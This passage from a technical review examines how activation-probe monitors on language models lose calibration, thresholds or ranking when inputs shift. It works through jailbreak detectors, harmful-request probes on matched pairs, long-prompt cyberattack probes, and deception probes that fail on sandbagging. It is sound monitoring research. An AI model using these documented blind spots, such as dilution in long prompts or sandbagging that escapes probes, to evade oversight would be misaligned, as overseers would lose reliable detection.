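| FPR at a threshold set for 5% | 5% | Median 7%, 95th percentile 26 to 31% |
| FPR at a threshold set for 95% TPR | 28% | Average 35%, 95th percentile 77 to 94% |
| Accuracy with a threshold midway between the class means | 90% | Average 88%, about 56% in the worst cases |
| ECE after Platt scaling | 0.023 | 0.156, 95th percentile 0.40 |

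For about one pair in twenty, the FPR was more than five times the intended 5%. For those pairs, 100,000 compliant texts would produce at least 26,000 false alarms instead of 5,000. A developer who looked only at the AUROC, the median FPR or the average accuracy would miss this and conclude that the probes transfer well.

Some of this variation comes from small samples. Most areas had 100 negatives for setting the threshold and another 100 for testing it. Even if two such areas had identical score distributions, the 95th percentile of the measured FPR would be about 12%. Smaller areas would vary more, so Sadhu and colleagues also examined a subset of 210 pairs that is less affected by small samples. A 95th percentile of 26 to 31% is too high to be mainly due to chance.

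A threshold can also be too strict for its new concept. Sadhu and colleagues tested several guard models, which are language models fine-tuned to flag harmful content, on the same regulatory violations. Qwen3Guard, with 8 billion parameters, ranked the examples well, with an AUROC of about 0.9. But at its original threshold, it caught only about 8% of violations, with an FPR of 0.2% and an F1 of 0.16. Choosing a new threshold from ten labelled pairs in each area raised the F1 to 0.77 without changing the model, and using all the calibration data raised it to 0.80.

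### How a shift in scores changes the error rates

AUROC compares positives and negatives from the same new area, so raising both classes' scores equally does not change it. The same shift does affect the error rates at a threshold set in the old area, because the threshold stays fixed while the scores rise.

In the normal-score model, a threshold set for an FPR of 5% lies 1.645 standard deviations above the mean of the negatives. Suppose that the new concept's negatives have a mean that is δ of those standard deviations higher and a standard deviation k times as large. The FPR becomes

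FPR = 1 − Φ((1.645 − δ) / k)

Raising the mean by half a standard deviation increases the rate from 5% to 12.6%. Making the standard deviation 30% larger increases it to 10.3%, and doing both increases it to 19%. The next table starts from a separation of 2.35, which corresponds to the AUROC of 0.952 within each area.

| Change in the new area | FPR | TPR | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 76% | 0.952 |
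| Both classes score 0.5 higher | 12.6% | 89% | 0.952 |
| Both classes score 1 higher | 26% | 96% | 0.952 |
| Both classes score 0.5 lower | 1.6% | 58% | 0.952 |
| All scores lie 30% further from the mean of the negatives | 10.3% | 86% | 0.952 |
| Only the negatives score 0.5 higher | 12.6% | 76% | 0.905 |
| Only the negatives have a 30% larger standard deviation | 10.3% | 76% | 0.924 |

A shift of one standard deviation in both classes would therefore produce an FPR of 26% without making the ranking any worse. Average AUROC fell from 0.952 to 0.943, which corresponds to a fall in separation of only about 5%, from 2.35 to 2.24.

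Shifts of this size need little overlap between the probe's direction and the difference between two areas. If the negatives have average activations a₁ in the old area and a₂ in the new one, the mean score changes by

v·(a₂ − a₁)

where v is the unit-length probe direction. Suppose a₂ − a₁ has a length of 20 and a cosine of 0.05 with v, so that it is almost perpendicular to the probe. The mean score still rises by 1. If the negatives' scores have a standard deviation of 2, that is a shift of half a standard deviation. Texts about cryptocurrency and texts about medical records could easily differ this much for reasons that have nothing to do with compliance.

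The same shift also distorts probabilities. With a separation of 2.35, raising every score by half a standard deviation adds 1.18 to the log odds, which multiplies the odds by 3.2. An input that should get a probability of 50% then gets 76%. With a separation of 4, it would get 88%, so the same shift can distort a better probe's probabilities more.

Strict thresholds are also more sensitive to changes in the distribution of negative scores. At a threshold set for an FPR of 0.1%, raising the negatives' mean by half a standard deviation gives an FPR of 0.48%, nearly five times the intended rate. Increasing their standard deviation by 30% instead gives 0.87%, nearly nine times the intended rate. At a threshold set for 5%, the same changes multiply the FPR by 2.5 and 2.1. A small difference in spread between two concepts may therefore be tolerable for a dashboard that highlights one text in twenty,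 but not for a monitor meant to interrupt one conversation in a thousand.

For this reason, *Beyond AUROC* (2026), which studies detectors of attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, measures the two effects separately. It compares the actual FPR on new harmless text with the intended FPR, and uses AUROC only to measure changes in ranking.

### Twenty areas and almost one direction

The compliance experiment is a favourable case for transfer because the 20 directions are nearly the same. Sadhu and colleagues found that the directions had a participation ratio, which estimates how many directions a set of vectors effectively spans, of 1.47, compared with 18 for random vectors. A single direction built from all the areas had an AUROC of 0.953, as good as the separate directions. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, the directions were somewhat more varied, with ratios of 3.5 and 3.2, and moving a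 probe reduced AUROC slightly more (by 0.012 and 0.020, compared with 0.009).

The probes may be detecting mostly whether a text sounds like an account of wrongdoing, since their shared direction doesn't seem to represent compliance with any particular rule. When the researchers deleted the rule from each text and rebuilt the probes, the average AUROC was 0.955, slightly higher than before. Replacing the rule with one from a different area gave the same result. A direction for positive and negative sentiment, built from film reviews, reached 0.914 on the same task.

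So the experiment comes close to applying one probe for one broad concept to 20 kinds of text, and the threshold still failed badly for some pairs. Deception and sycophancy probes are less likely to share a direction, so using one concept's probe to score the other is likely to hurt ranking as well.

### When ranking also fails

Sadhu and colleagues tested larger moves with 11 datasets. Four were about compliance. One of these was the collection that contains the 20 areas, and the other three came from TRIDENT, a benchmark based on professional codes in finance, law and medicine. The remaining seven datasets were about safety, such as toxic messages and harmful requests. When they built one direction from ten of the datasets and tested it on the eleventh, the average AUROC was 0.728, compared with 0.849 for probes built and tested on the same dataset.

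They then withheld a whole family of datasets when building the direction. A direction built only from compliance data had an average AUROC of 0.552 on the safety datasets, with every dataset between 0.50 and 0.60. A direction built only from safety data averaged 0.476 on the compliance datasets.

The second average combines very different results. The safety direction had an AUROC of 0.784 on the collection of 20 areas, but only 0.294 on TRIDENT's finance questions and 0.314 on its law questions. An AUROC below 0.5 means that violations tend to score lower than compliant examples. In the normal-score model, a probe with an AUROC of 0.294 catches only 0.8% of violations at an FPR of 5%. A new threshold can't fix such a probe, although reversing its sign might.

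A concept's name is also an unreliable guide to what will transfer. A direction from the 20-area collection had AUROCs of only 0.40 to 0.60 on the TRIDENT datasets, although all four are about compliance. Yet a direction from the safety dataset Aegis 1.0 reached 0.875 on the 20-area collection.

Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, found similar differences within concepts. He trained probes on Gemma-3-27B to detect high-stakes situations, replies that could harm a person, and replies that follow the user's instructions. Each concept covered four to six kinds of conversation. For instruction-following, the kinds differed in how the reply went wrong, such as by refusing without good reason, contradicting a source or adding embellishments. He trained a probe on one kind and tested it on the concept's other kinds.

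| Concept | AUROC on other kinds, generated text | AUROC on other kinds, real data |
|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situations | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Harmful replies | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Following instructions | 0.80 | 0.59 |

A probe trained to detect unjustified refusals may therefore detect embellishment poorly, even though both count as failures to follow instructions. The experiment measured only ranking, so a threshold could have transferred worse than the ranking did.

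Improving a poor ranking may not take many examples. When Checkervarty trained probes on examples of the same kind as the test data, the median number needed for half of the eventual improvement in AUROC was between 7 and 17, depending on the concept and the source of the text. Mahalanobis cosine similarity can help show whether a probe's ranking will carry over, but it doesn't provide a threshold.

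### When a shared threshold would work

One threshold gives several concepts the same FPR only if the same share of each concept's negatives scores above it. In the normal-score model with equal standard deviations, keeping the FPR between 4% and 6% requires the mean negative scores of the concepts to agree to within about a tenth of a standard deviation. Raw scores are unlikely to meet this condition by chance.

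Standardised scores can meet it, provided that the negatives come from comparable texts and have similar tails. However, a shared threshold of 1.645 on standardised scores is the same as a raw threshold of

m + 1.645s

for each concept, where m and s are that concept's own mean and standard deviation. The developer has still set a separate threshold for every concept, and needs negatives for each one to do so. Tail shares also allow a shared threshold, without the assumption about tails.

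To act at the same probability for every concept, one can use a shared threshold, such as 80%, if each concept has an accurate calibration map and the right base rate. The threshold works even if the separations differ between concepts, but the false-positive rates will differ too.

A shift in scores between concepts also adds fewer errors at a shared threshold when the classes are very far apart. With a separation of 6 standard deviations and a threshold at the midpoint, the FPR is 0.13% and the TPR 99.87%. If both classes score half a standard deviation higher for another concept, the FPR rises to 0.6% and the TPR to 99.98%. With a separation of 2, the same shift raises the FPR from 16% to 31%. Even 0.6% may be too high for a rare concept, since it means about 600 false alarms per 100,000 negatives.

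When a probe still ranks examples well in a new area, Sadhu and colleagues recommend keeping its direction and resetting the threshold for that area. Even a few negatives from the new concept can help. In the normal-score model, estimating m and s from 20 negatives and aiming for an FPR of 5% typically gives a true FPR between 2.3% and 9.7%. With 100 negatives, the range is 3.6% to 6.8%. A developer who needs 95% confidence that the FPR is at most 5%, without assuming normally distributed scores, needs at least 59 independent negatives from the new concept.

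## Keeping the concept and changing the inputs

Standardised scores, tail shares and calibrated probabilities all depend on reference examples, so they make concepts comparable only on text like those examples. Suppose a developer standardises the scores of deception, sycophancy and toxicity probes on a curated collection of prompts. At a threshold of 1.645, each probe has an FPR of 5%. Real users write differently, which shifts the average activation that all three probes read. The shift is the same vector for each probe, but its projection differs because the probes have different directions:

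| Probe | Shift in the mean score of negatives | FPR at 1.645 |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | −0.5 | 1.6% |
| Sycophancy | 0 | 5% |
| Toxicity | +1 | 26% |

The toxicity probe now raises 16 times as many false alarms as the deception probe, although nobody has changed a probe or a threshold.

Comparing the average AUROC across datasets with the AUROC on their pooled examples can reveal this sort of drift. Differences in scale between datasets don't affect the average, but they do affect the pooled AUROC, which also compares positives from one dataset with negatives from another. *Latent Undertow* (2026) tested probes on datasets held out of training. A small neural network had an average AUROC of 0.844 but a pooled AUROC of 0.747, while a linear probe had a pooled AUROC of 0.845. In the normal-score model with two datasets of equal size, a shift of just over two standard deviations between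 them would cause a drop as large as the neural network's. Some of that drop may come from training instead, because a separately trained probe scored each held-out dataset.

A new threshold can correct for some changes but not others. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), a study of car detection by laser scanner, distinguishes the two for a system that must keep the share of wrong detections below a limit. If all the scores shift, a new threshold restores the old performance. If the scores of correct and wrong detections overlap more, no threshold can accept as many correct detections as before within the limit.

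### When the threshold fails but the ranking holds

*Beyond AUROC* provides the clearest test on real users' prompts. It examines detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards. One detector was a logistic probe trained on 800 harmless and 800 malicious prompts. *Beyond AUROC* set the probe's threshold for a 5% FPR on 200 curated instructions from the Dolly collection, then applied the probe to harmless prompts from ToxicChat and WildChat, two collections of real chatbot conversations. For comparison, it also set a threshold on separate ToxicChat prompts. In the table, detection is the TPR averaged over twelve jailbreak families.

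| Model | FPR on ToxicChat, Dolly threshold | FPR on WildChat, Dolly threshold | Detection, Dolly threshold | Detection, ToxicChat threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 19.8% | 23.2% | 95.4% | 70.5% |
| Llama-3 | 12.4% | 17.4% | 88.0% | 68.3% |
| Mistral | 16.6% | 25.6% | 76.5% | 50.6% |
| Vicuna | 16.4% | 15.2% | 76.5% | 40.3% |

The Dolly threshold produced two to five times as many false alarms as intended. With a calibration set of 200 prompts, an FPR above about 9% would occur by chance only 5% of the time, and every figure in the table is higher than that. Removing WildChat prompts with obvious signs of a jailbreak made little difference. For another detector, a threshold from an equally small sample of ToxicChat prompts gave a lower FPR than the Dolly threshold, so the source of the prompts mattered more than their number. Gao's guarantee on AgentDojo probably failed for a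 similar reason, since the calibration and test tasks differed.

The probe's training data also contributed. Its harmless examples included 300 Dolly prompts, and other Dolly prompts scored lower than real users' prompts. A threshold based on those other Dolly prompts was therefore too low. A developer who takes training and calibration negatives from the same collection can make this mistake even without reusing any prompts.

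Setting the threshold on ToxicChat lowered the FPR on Llama-2 to 4%, but detection also fell, from 95.4% to 70.5%. The higher detection rate had depended on flagging a fifth of harmless prompts, so the drop does not mean the probe got worse. With thresholds set for an FPR of 1%, average detection was only 19 to 42%, depending on the model, although average AUROC was 0.88 to 0.95.

Averages also hid families that a detector almost entirely missed. The most extreme cases involved MTK, a detector that compares a prompt's activations at each layer with those of 1,600 reference prompts, half of them malicious. At a threshold set for a 5% false positive rate on ToxicChat, it caught 11.4% of one family on Llama-2 and 0.2% on Llama-3. Its AUROCs for that family were 0.942 and 0.918, which would correspond to TPRs of 72% and 63% in the normal-score model.

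The normal-score model fails here because the family's scores are bunched together. Suppose every prompt in a family scores higher than 94% of harmless prompts and lower than the other 6%. The AUROC is then 0.94, but the TPR is zero at an FPR of 5% and 100% at an FPR of 7%. Nearly this happened on Llama-2, where the family's TPR rose from 11.4% to 100% as the FPR rose from 5.4% to 7.6%.

The logistic probe missed the same family on three of the four models, but not always for the same reason. On Llama-2 its AUROC for the family was 0.882, so it ranked most of these prompts above most harmless ones. On Llama-3 the AUROC was 0.586. A slightly lower threshold might help on Llama-2, but on Llama-3 the probe's scores barely separate the two groups.

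*Beyond AUROC* also tried changing MTK's reference prompts. On Llama-3, replacing 200 of the 800 malicious prompts with examples resembling the missed family raised detection of that family from 0.2% to 100%, but average detection of the other eleven families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the same change slightly reduced detection of the missed family and cut average detection of the others from 47.2% to 9.5%. Adding examples of a missed subgroup can therefore make a detector worse overall, even if the developer resets the threshold afterwards.

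### Longer inputs

Length can change scores even when the relevant part of the text stays the same. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) studied probes that use the activations of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes on short prompts, then tested them on prompts that contained whole code repositories. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

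To choose each threshold, they minimised a weighted average of error rates on validation data:

loss = Σ (weight × error rate) / Σ weights

False-positive rates on ordinary traffic had a weight of 50, false-positive rates on harmless security questions had a weight of 2, and the shares of attacks missed had a weight of 5. A threshold that raises the false-positive rate on ordinary traffic by one percentage point is therefore worthwhile only if it catches at least ten percentage points more of the attacks. The validation data contained no long prompts, so the choice of threshold did not account for how length affects the scores.

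| How the probe combines tokens | FPR, short | Attacks missed, short | FPR, long | Attacks missed, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average of linear scores | 1.1% | 13.7% | 0.5% | 99.1% |
| Weighted average (attention) | 0.3% | 10.0% | 0% | 87.9% |
| Highest score from each of 20 parts of the probe, added together | 1.1% | 9.5% | 82.1% | 0% |
| Weighted average in each ten-token window, then the highest window | 0.7% | 8.6% | 1.2% | 3.0% |
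| Weighted average, trained on long prompts too | 0.6% | 9.4% | 1.2% | 1.3% |

Averaging scores across tokens dilutes a short attack. If 100 tokens of a 900,000-token prompt are harmful, they make up about 0.01% of a plain average. Taking the highest score avoids dilution, but every token is another chance for a false alarm, and the false positive rate reached 82%.

Averaging over short windows first reduces both problems, because one odd token has less influence and a short attack can still largely determine the average of its own window. Training on long prompts worked about as well but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

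Kramár and colleagues don't report AUROC on the long prompts, so we can't tell how much a separate threshold for long prompts would have helped. For the probe that adds up the highest scores, a higher threshold might remove many false alarms while still catching most attacks. For the plain average, the harmful tokens may change the score so little that the probe no longer reliably ranks attacks above harmless prompts. Either way, if a developer used the same threshold for two concepts, one scored by averages and the other by maxima, longer prompts would lower the false-alarm rate for the first and raise it for the second.

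### When the probabilities fail but the ranking holds

Calibration can fail when the wording changes and the task stays the same. In *Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing*, Paganelli, Civelli and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to predict, before a model began to answer, whether it would solve a mathematics problem. They translated 3,000 problems from English into nine other languages and had eight model configurations attempt each version five times. They compared three sets of training examples. The results are averages over the eight configurations and the nine non-English languages.

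| Training examples | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| 2,100 in English | 0.697 | 0.095 |
| 210 in each of the ten languages | 0.724 | 0.038 |
| 2,100 in the language being tested | 0.746 | 0.032 |

Compared with training in the test language, training only in English lowered AUROC by 0.049 but tripled the ECE. Spreading the same number of labels over ten languages removed about 90% of the extra calibration error and just over half of the AUROC loss. A developer who expects several kinds of input can therefore get much better probabilities without labelling more examples, though 210 examples per language may not be enough for a harder concept.

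The models themselves do worse in some languages, which is part of the problem. Qwen3-4B solved 71.6% of the problems in English but only 14.5% in Swahili. The English-trained probe's predictions must have reflected some of this difference, because its ECE was 0.125 and would have been at least 0.21 if its average prediction had stayed at 71.6% in every language.

Platt scaling corrected only part of the error. Paganelli and colleagues fitted one map for each model on pooled examples from all ten languages. For Qwen3-4B, this reduced the English-trained probe's ECE from 0.125 to 0.099, still more than twice the 0.043 of the probe trained on all ten languages. One map can't correct errors that differ between languages. Suppose a score of 0.6 means a 70% chance of success in French and a 20% chance in Swahili. With equal numbers of examples from each language, the map would return 45%, which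 is wrong by 25 percentage points for both languages.

The study also tested a system that compares scores from different probes. Eight probes each used Qwen3-4B's activations to predict a different model's success on a problem, and a router sent the problem to the model with the highest score. This resembles choosing the strongest of eight concepts, because a probe whose scores are too high will have the highest score too often.

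| Method of choosing a model | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| English-trained probes | 80.8% |
| English-trained probes after Platt scaling | 85.0% |
| Probes trained on ten languages | 86.6% |
| Always the model with the highest average success | 85.9% |

The router did worse with the original English-trained scores than it would have done by ignoring them. Platt scaling preserved each probe's ranking of problems, so the gain of 4.2 percentage points came entirely from changing how the eight scores compared with one another. The probes trained on ten languages also ranked problems better, so calibration doesn't explain all of their advantage. Their lead over always choosing the best model was within the margin of error, but they reduced estimated cost by 13%.

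Changing the style of the text can have a similar effect within one language. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, took 500 questions from a US medical licensing exam and had a language model write each in four styles. They trained probes on the textbook-style versions to detect whether an answer was correct. Across four models, the average AUROC was 0.775 on new questions in that style and 0.095 lower on the other styles. The next table shows the ECE.

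| Style | Raw | After Platt scaling | After isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 0.231 | 0.086 | 0.094 |
| Patient's question | 0.377 | 0.151 | 0.318 |
| Clinical note | 0.356 | 0.135 | 0.215 |
| Colloquial | 0.400 | 0.166 | 0.308 |

The probes were poorly calibrated even on textbook questions, so the change of style accounts for only part of the raw error. Isotonic regression did worse than Platt scaling, probably because about 100 calibration examples were too few. The test sets were just as small, which inflates the ECE. Even a perfectly calibrated probe would have a measured ECE of about 0.10 on 100 examples if its predictions were spread evenly over ten groups. The 0.086 error on textbook questions after Platt scaling could therefore be mostly noise, but the raw errors are too large to explain this way.

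Mishra and colleagues also looked for the threshold that best separated correct from incorrect answers in each style. For Llama-3-8B it was 0.64 for textbook questions, 0.97 for patients' questions, 1.00 for clinical notes and 0.04 for colloquial text. Using these thresholds instead of a fixed 0.5 raised accuracy by only 2.5 to 5.5 percentage points, even though the researchers chose them on the test examples. The probabilities were often close to 0 or 1, so a large change in the threshold could reclassify only a few answers.

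A probe sometimes stays calibrated even when the base rate changes a lot. Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, trained a probe on Qwen3-14B to predict whether the model's answers to trivia questions were correct, using the activation between its reasoning and its answer. They then applied it unchanged to other datasets.

| Dataset | Share of answers correct | AUROC | ECE |
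|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, the training task | 73% | 0.948 | 0.015 |
| EntityQuestions, also factual | 27% | 0.913 | 0.014 |
| MATH-500, mathematics | 94% | 0.864 | 0.398 |

On EntityQuestions, the share of correct answers fell by 46 percentage points, but the ECE did not increase. The usual correction for a new base rate would have divided the predicted odds of a correct answer by about seven and made the probabilities much worse. That correction is valid only if nothing but the mix of correct and incorrect answers has changed. Here the probe's scores seem to have already reflected the larger share of questions that were hard for the model, so its average prediction fell with the accuracy.

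On MATH-500, the probe still ranked answers well, but its probabilities were far too low. Xi and colleagues connect this to the higher accuracy, but a change in the base rate alone can't explain an ECE of 0.398. If only the mix of correct and incorrect answers had changed, the average prediction would have risen above 73%, and the ECE would have been less than about 0.22. So the change of subject must also have lowered the scores. To correct probabilities on a new kind of input, developers need some labelled examples from it, not just an estimate of the new base rate.

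### When the ranking fails too

A probe can rank broad categories almost perfectly and still fail on close comparisons. In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) built difference-in-means probes for harmful requests in five language models. The positive examples were harmful requests from AdvBench, and the negative examples were ordinary instructions from Alpaca. He set each threshold to catch about 95% of a separate set of harmful requests.

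He then tested the probes on 70 matched pairs of requests. Language models wrote the candidates, and Schwarz checked that both requests in a pair had the same topic and a similar form, but that only one asked for something harmful. For instance, a pair might contrast examining a malicious program during an authorised investigation with adapting it for use without permission. The last column gives the average of the FPR and the share of harmful requests missed, using a new threshold he chose on other matched pairs.

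| Model | AUROC, broad test | AUROC, matched pairs | TPR, original threshold | FPR, original threshold | Average error, new threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.998 | 0.701 | 100% | 98.6% | 32.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.996 | 0.751 | 98.6% | 98.6% | 32.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.999 | 0.812 | 94.3% | 81.4% | 22.9% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.997 | 0.818 | 100% | 97.1% | 28.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.999 | 0.860 | 94.3% | 68.6% | 22.9% |

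The original thresholds flagged nearly everything on these topics. They had seemed safe because the FPR was at most 1.2% on XSTest, a standard test designed to be difficult, made up of harmless requests that can look harmful.

New thresholds helped, but they could not restore the lost separation. In the normal-score model, the lowest possible average error is 36% at an AUROC of 0.70 and 22% at 0.86, close to what Schwarz found. By contrast, transfers between 20 areas of regulation usually preserved the ranking, and a new threshold was often enough.

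The probes retained some information about harm, since the harmful request scored higher than its harmless partner in 83 to 93% of pairs. But a monitor scores requests one at a time and compares every score with the same threshold. Under the normal-score model, the figures for Llama imply a correlation of about 0.7 between the two scores in a pair, so most of the variation came from what the two requests had in common, such as the topic. A harmless request on a dangerous topic can therefore score higher than a harmful request on a milder one.

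Logistic regression and two kinds of nonlinear probe, trained on the same broad data, made the opposite error. Their FPR on the matched pairs was at most 21%, but they caught only 20 to 67% of harmful requests. Classifiers that counted words had an AUROC of at least 0.976 on the broad test and at most 0.567 on the matched pairs. So the broad training task didn't require a probe to distinguish harmful intentions from dangerous vocabulary.

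When Schwarz trained new probes on matched pairs from three of the models, the probes reached AUROCs of 0.980 to 0.995 on held-out pairs, with average errors of 4 to 11%. The activations therefore contained enough information to separate the pairs, but the original directions didn't capture it. Whitened difference-in-means probes reached AUROCs of 0.945 to 0.974 without training on the matched pairs. But they used over 3,000 requests from 43 categories instead of 200 requests from two datasets, so it's unclear how much whitening contributed.

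Deception probes show a similar gap between the information in activations and what a probe's direction detects. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) tested a probe trained on one deception dataset on three others. The AUROC was 0.874 when a model had to confirm whether it had engaged in insider trading, 0.706 when it reported on its trading, and 0.606 for sandbagging (deliberately performing below its ability). Probes trained on each target dataset, using only the 100 directions of greatest variation, reached 0.936, 0.950 and 0.869 respectively.

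The ranking can even reverse. In five open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, probes trained on deceptive role-play had AUROCs of only 0.16 to 0.27 on sandbagging, so honest answers usually scored higher than deceptive ones. Reversing the sign would improve the ranking, but a developer would need labelled examples to know this was needed, and the reversed probe would fail on role-play. The role-play examples were free-form dialogues and the sandbagging examples were multiple-choice answers, so the probes may have learned features of the format instead of deception.

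Medical probes also lost much of their ranking ability when Mishra and colleagues replaced the US exam questions with questions from Indian medical entrance exams. The average AUROC fell by 0.21, to between 0.52 and 0.60 depending on the model. Rewriting 100 of the Indian questions in the style of the US exam barely changed the AUROC, which went from 0.561 to 0.559. Probes trained on the Indian questions reached 0.766, but on a test of only 20 questions. By elimination, Mishra and colleagues suspect that the drop came from how the examiners wrote the wrong answers. If so, two datasets can share a concept, a language and a format and still need different probes.

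### What to check first

When the inputs change, it makes sense to check first how well each concept's probe ranks positives above negatives, because no threshold or increasing calibration map can fix a poor ranking. The check requires labelled positives and negatives from the new inputs, including negatives that resemble the positives. An AUROC calculated with unrelated text as the negatives would have hidden the failure on Schwarz's matched pairs. If the AUROC has fallen substantially, the developer should retrain the probe before adjusting its threshold.

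If the ranking holds, the next step is to check each concept's FPR on current traffic. For a rare concept, the developer can estimate the FPR from unlabelled inputs, since nearly all of them are negatives. If 5% of inputs raise an alarm and 1% contain the concept, the FPR must lie between 4.0% and 5.1%, whatever the TPR. The developer can therefore compare alarm rates from month to month to see which concepts have drifted, without labelling every input.

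A probe can have a low overall FPR and still flag nearly every request from one group of users. Suppose 1% of harmless requests are legitimate security work, and a probe flags 98.6% of them and 0.5% of the other harmless requests. The overall FPR is only 1.5%. The developer should also measure the FPR on important groups of harmless inputs, such as security work, long documents and each major language.

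The TPR for each subgroup comes last because it depends on the threshold. The windowed probe in the Gemini study missed 3% of attacks in long prompts, but 26% of attacks spread over several turns of a conversation and 42% of attacks disguised by another language model. Each subgroup needs enough positives for a reliable estimate. One jailbreak family in *Beyond AUROC* had only 19 prompts, and MTK caught 7 of them on Mistral, so the 95% confidence interval for the TPR is about 16% to 62%.

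If a subgroup's TPR is too low, the developer can lower the threshold, but that will raise the FPR for all inputs. Adding examples of the subgroup to the training data may work better, but it changes the probe's scores, so the developer has to repeat all three checks.
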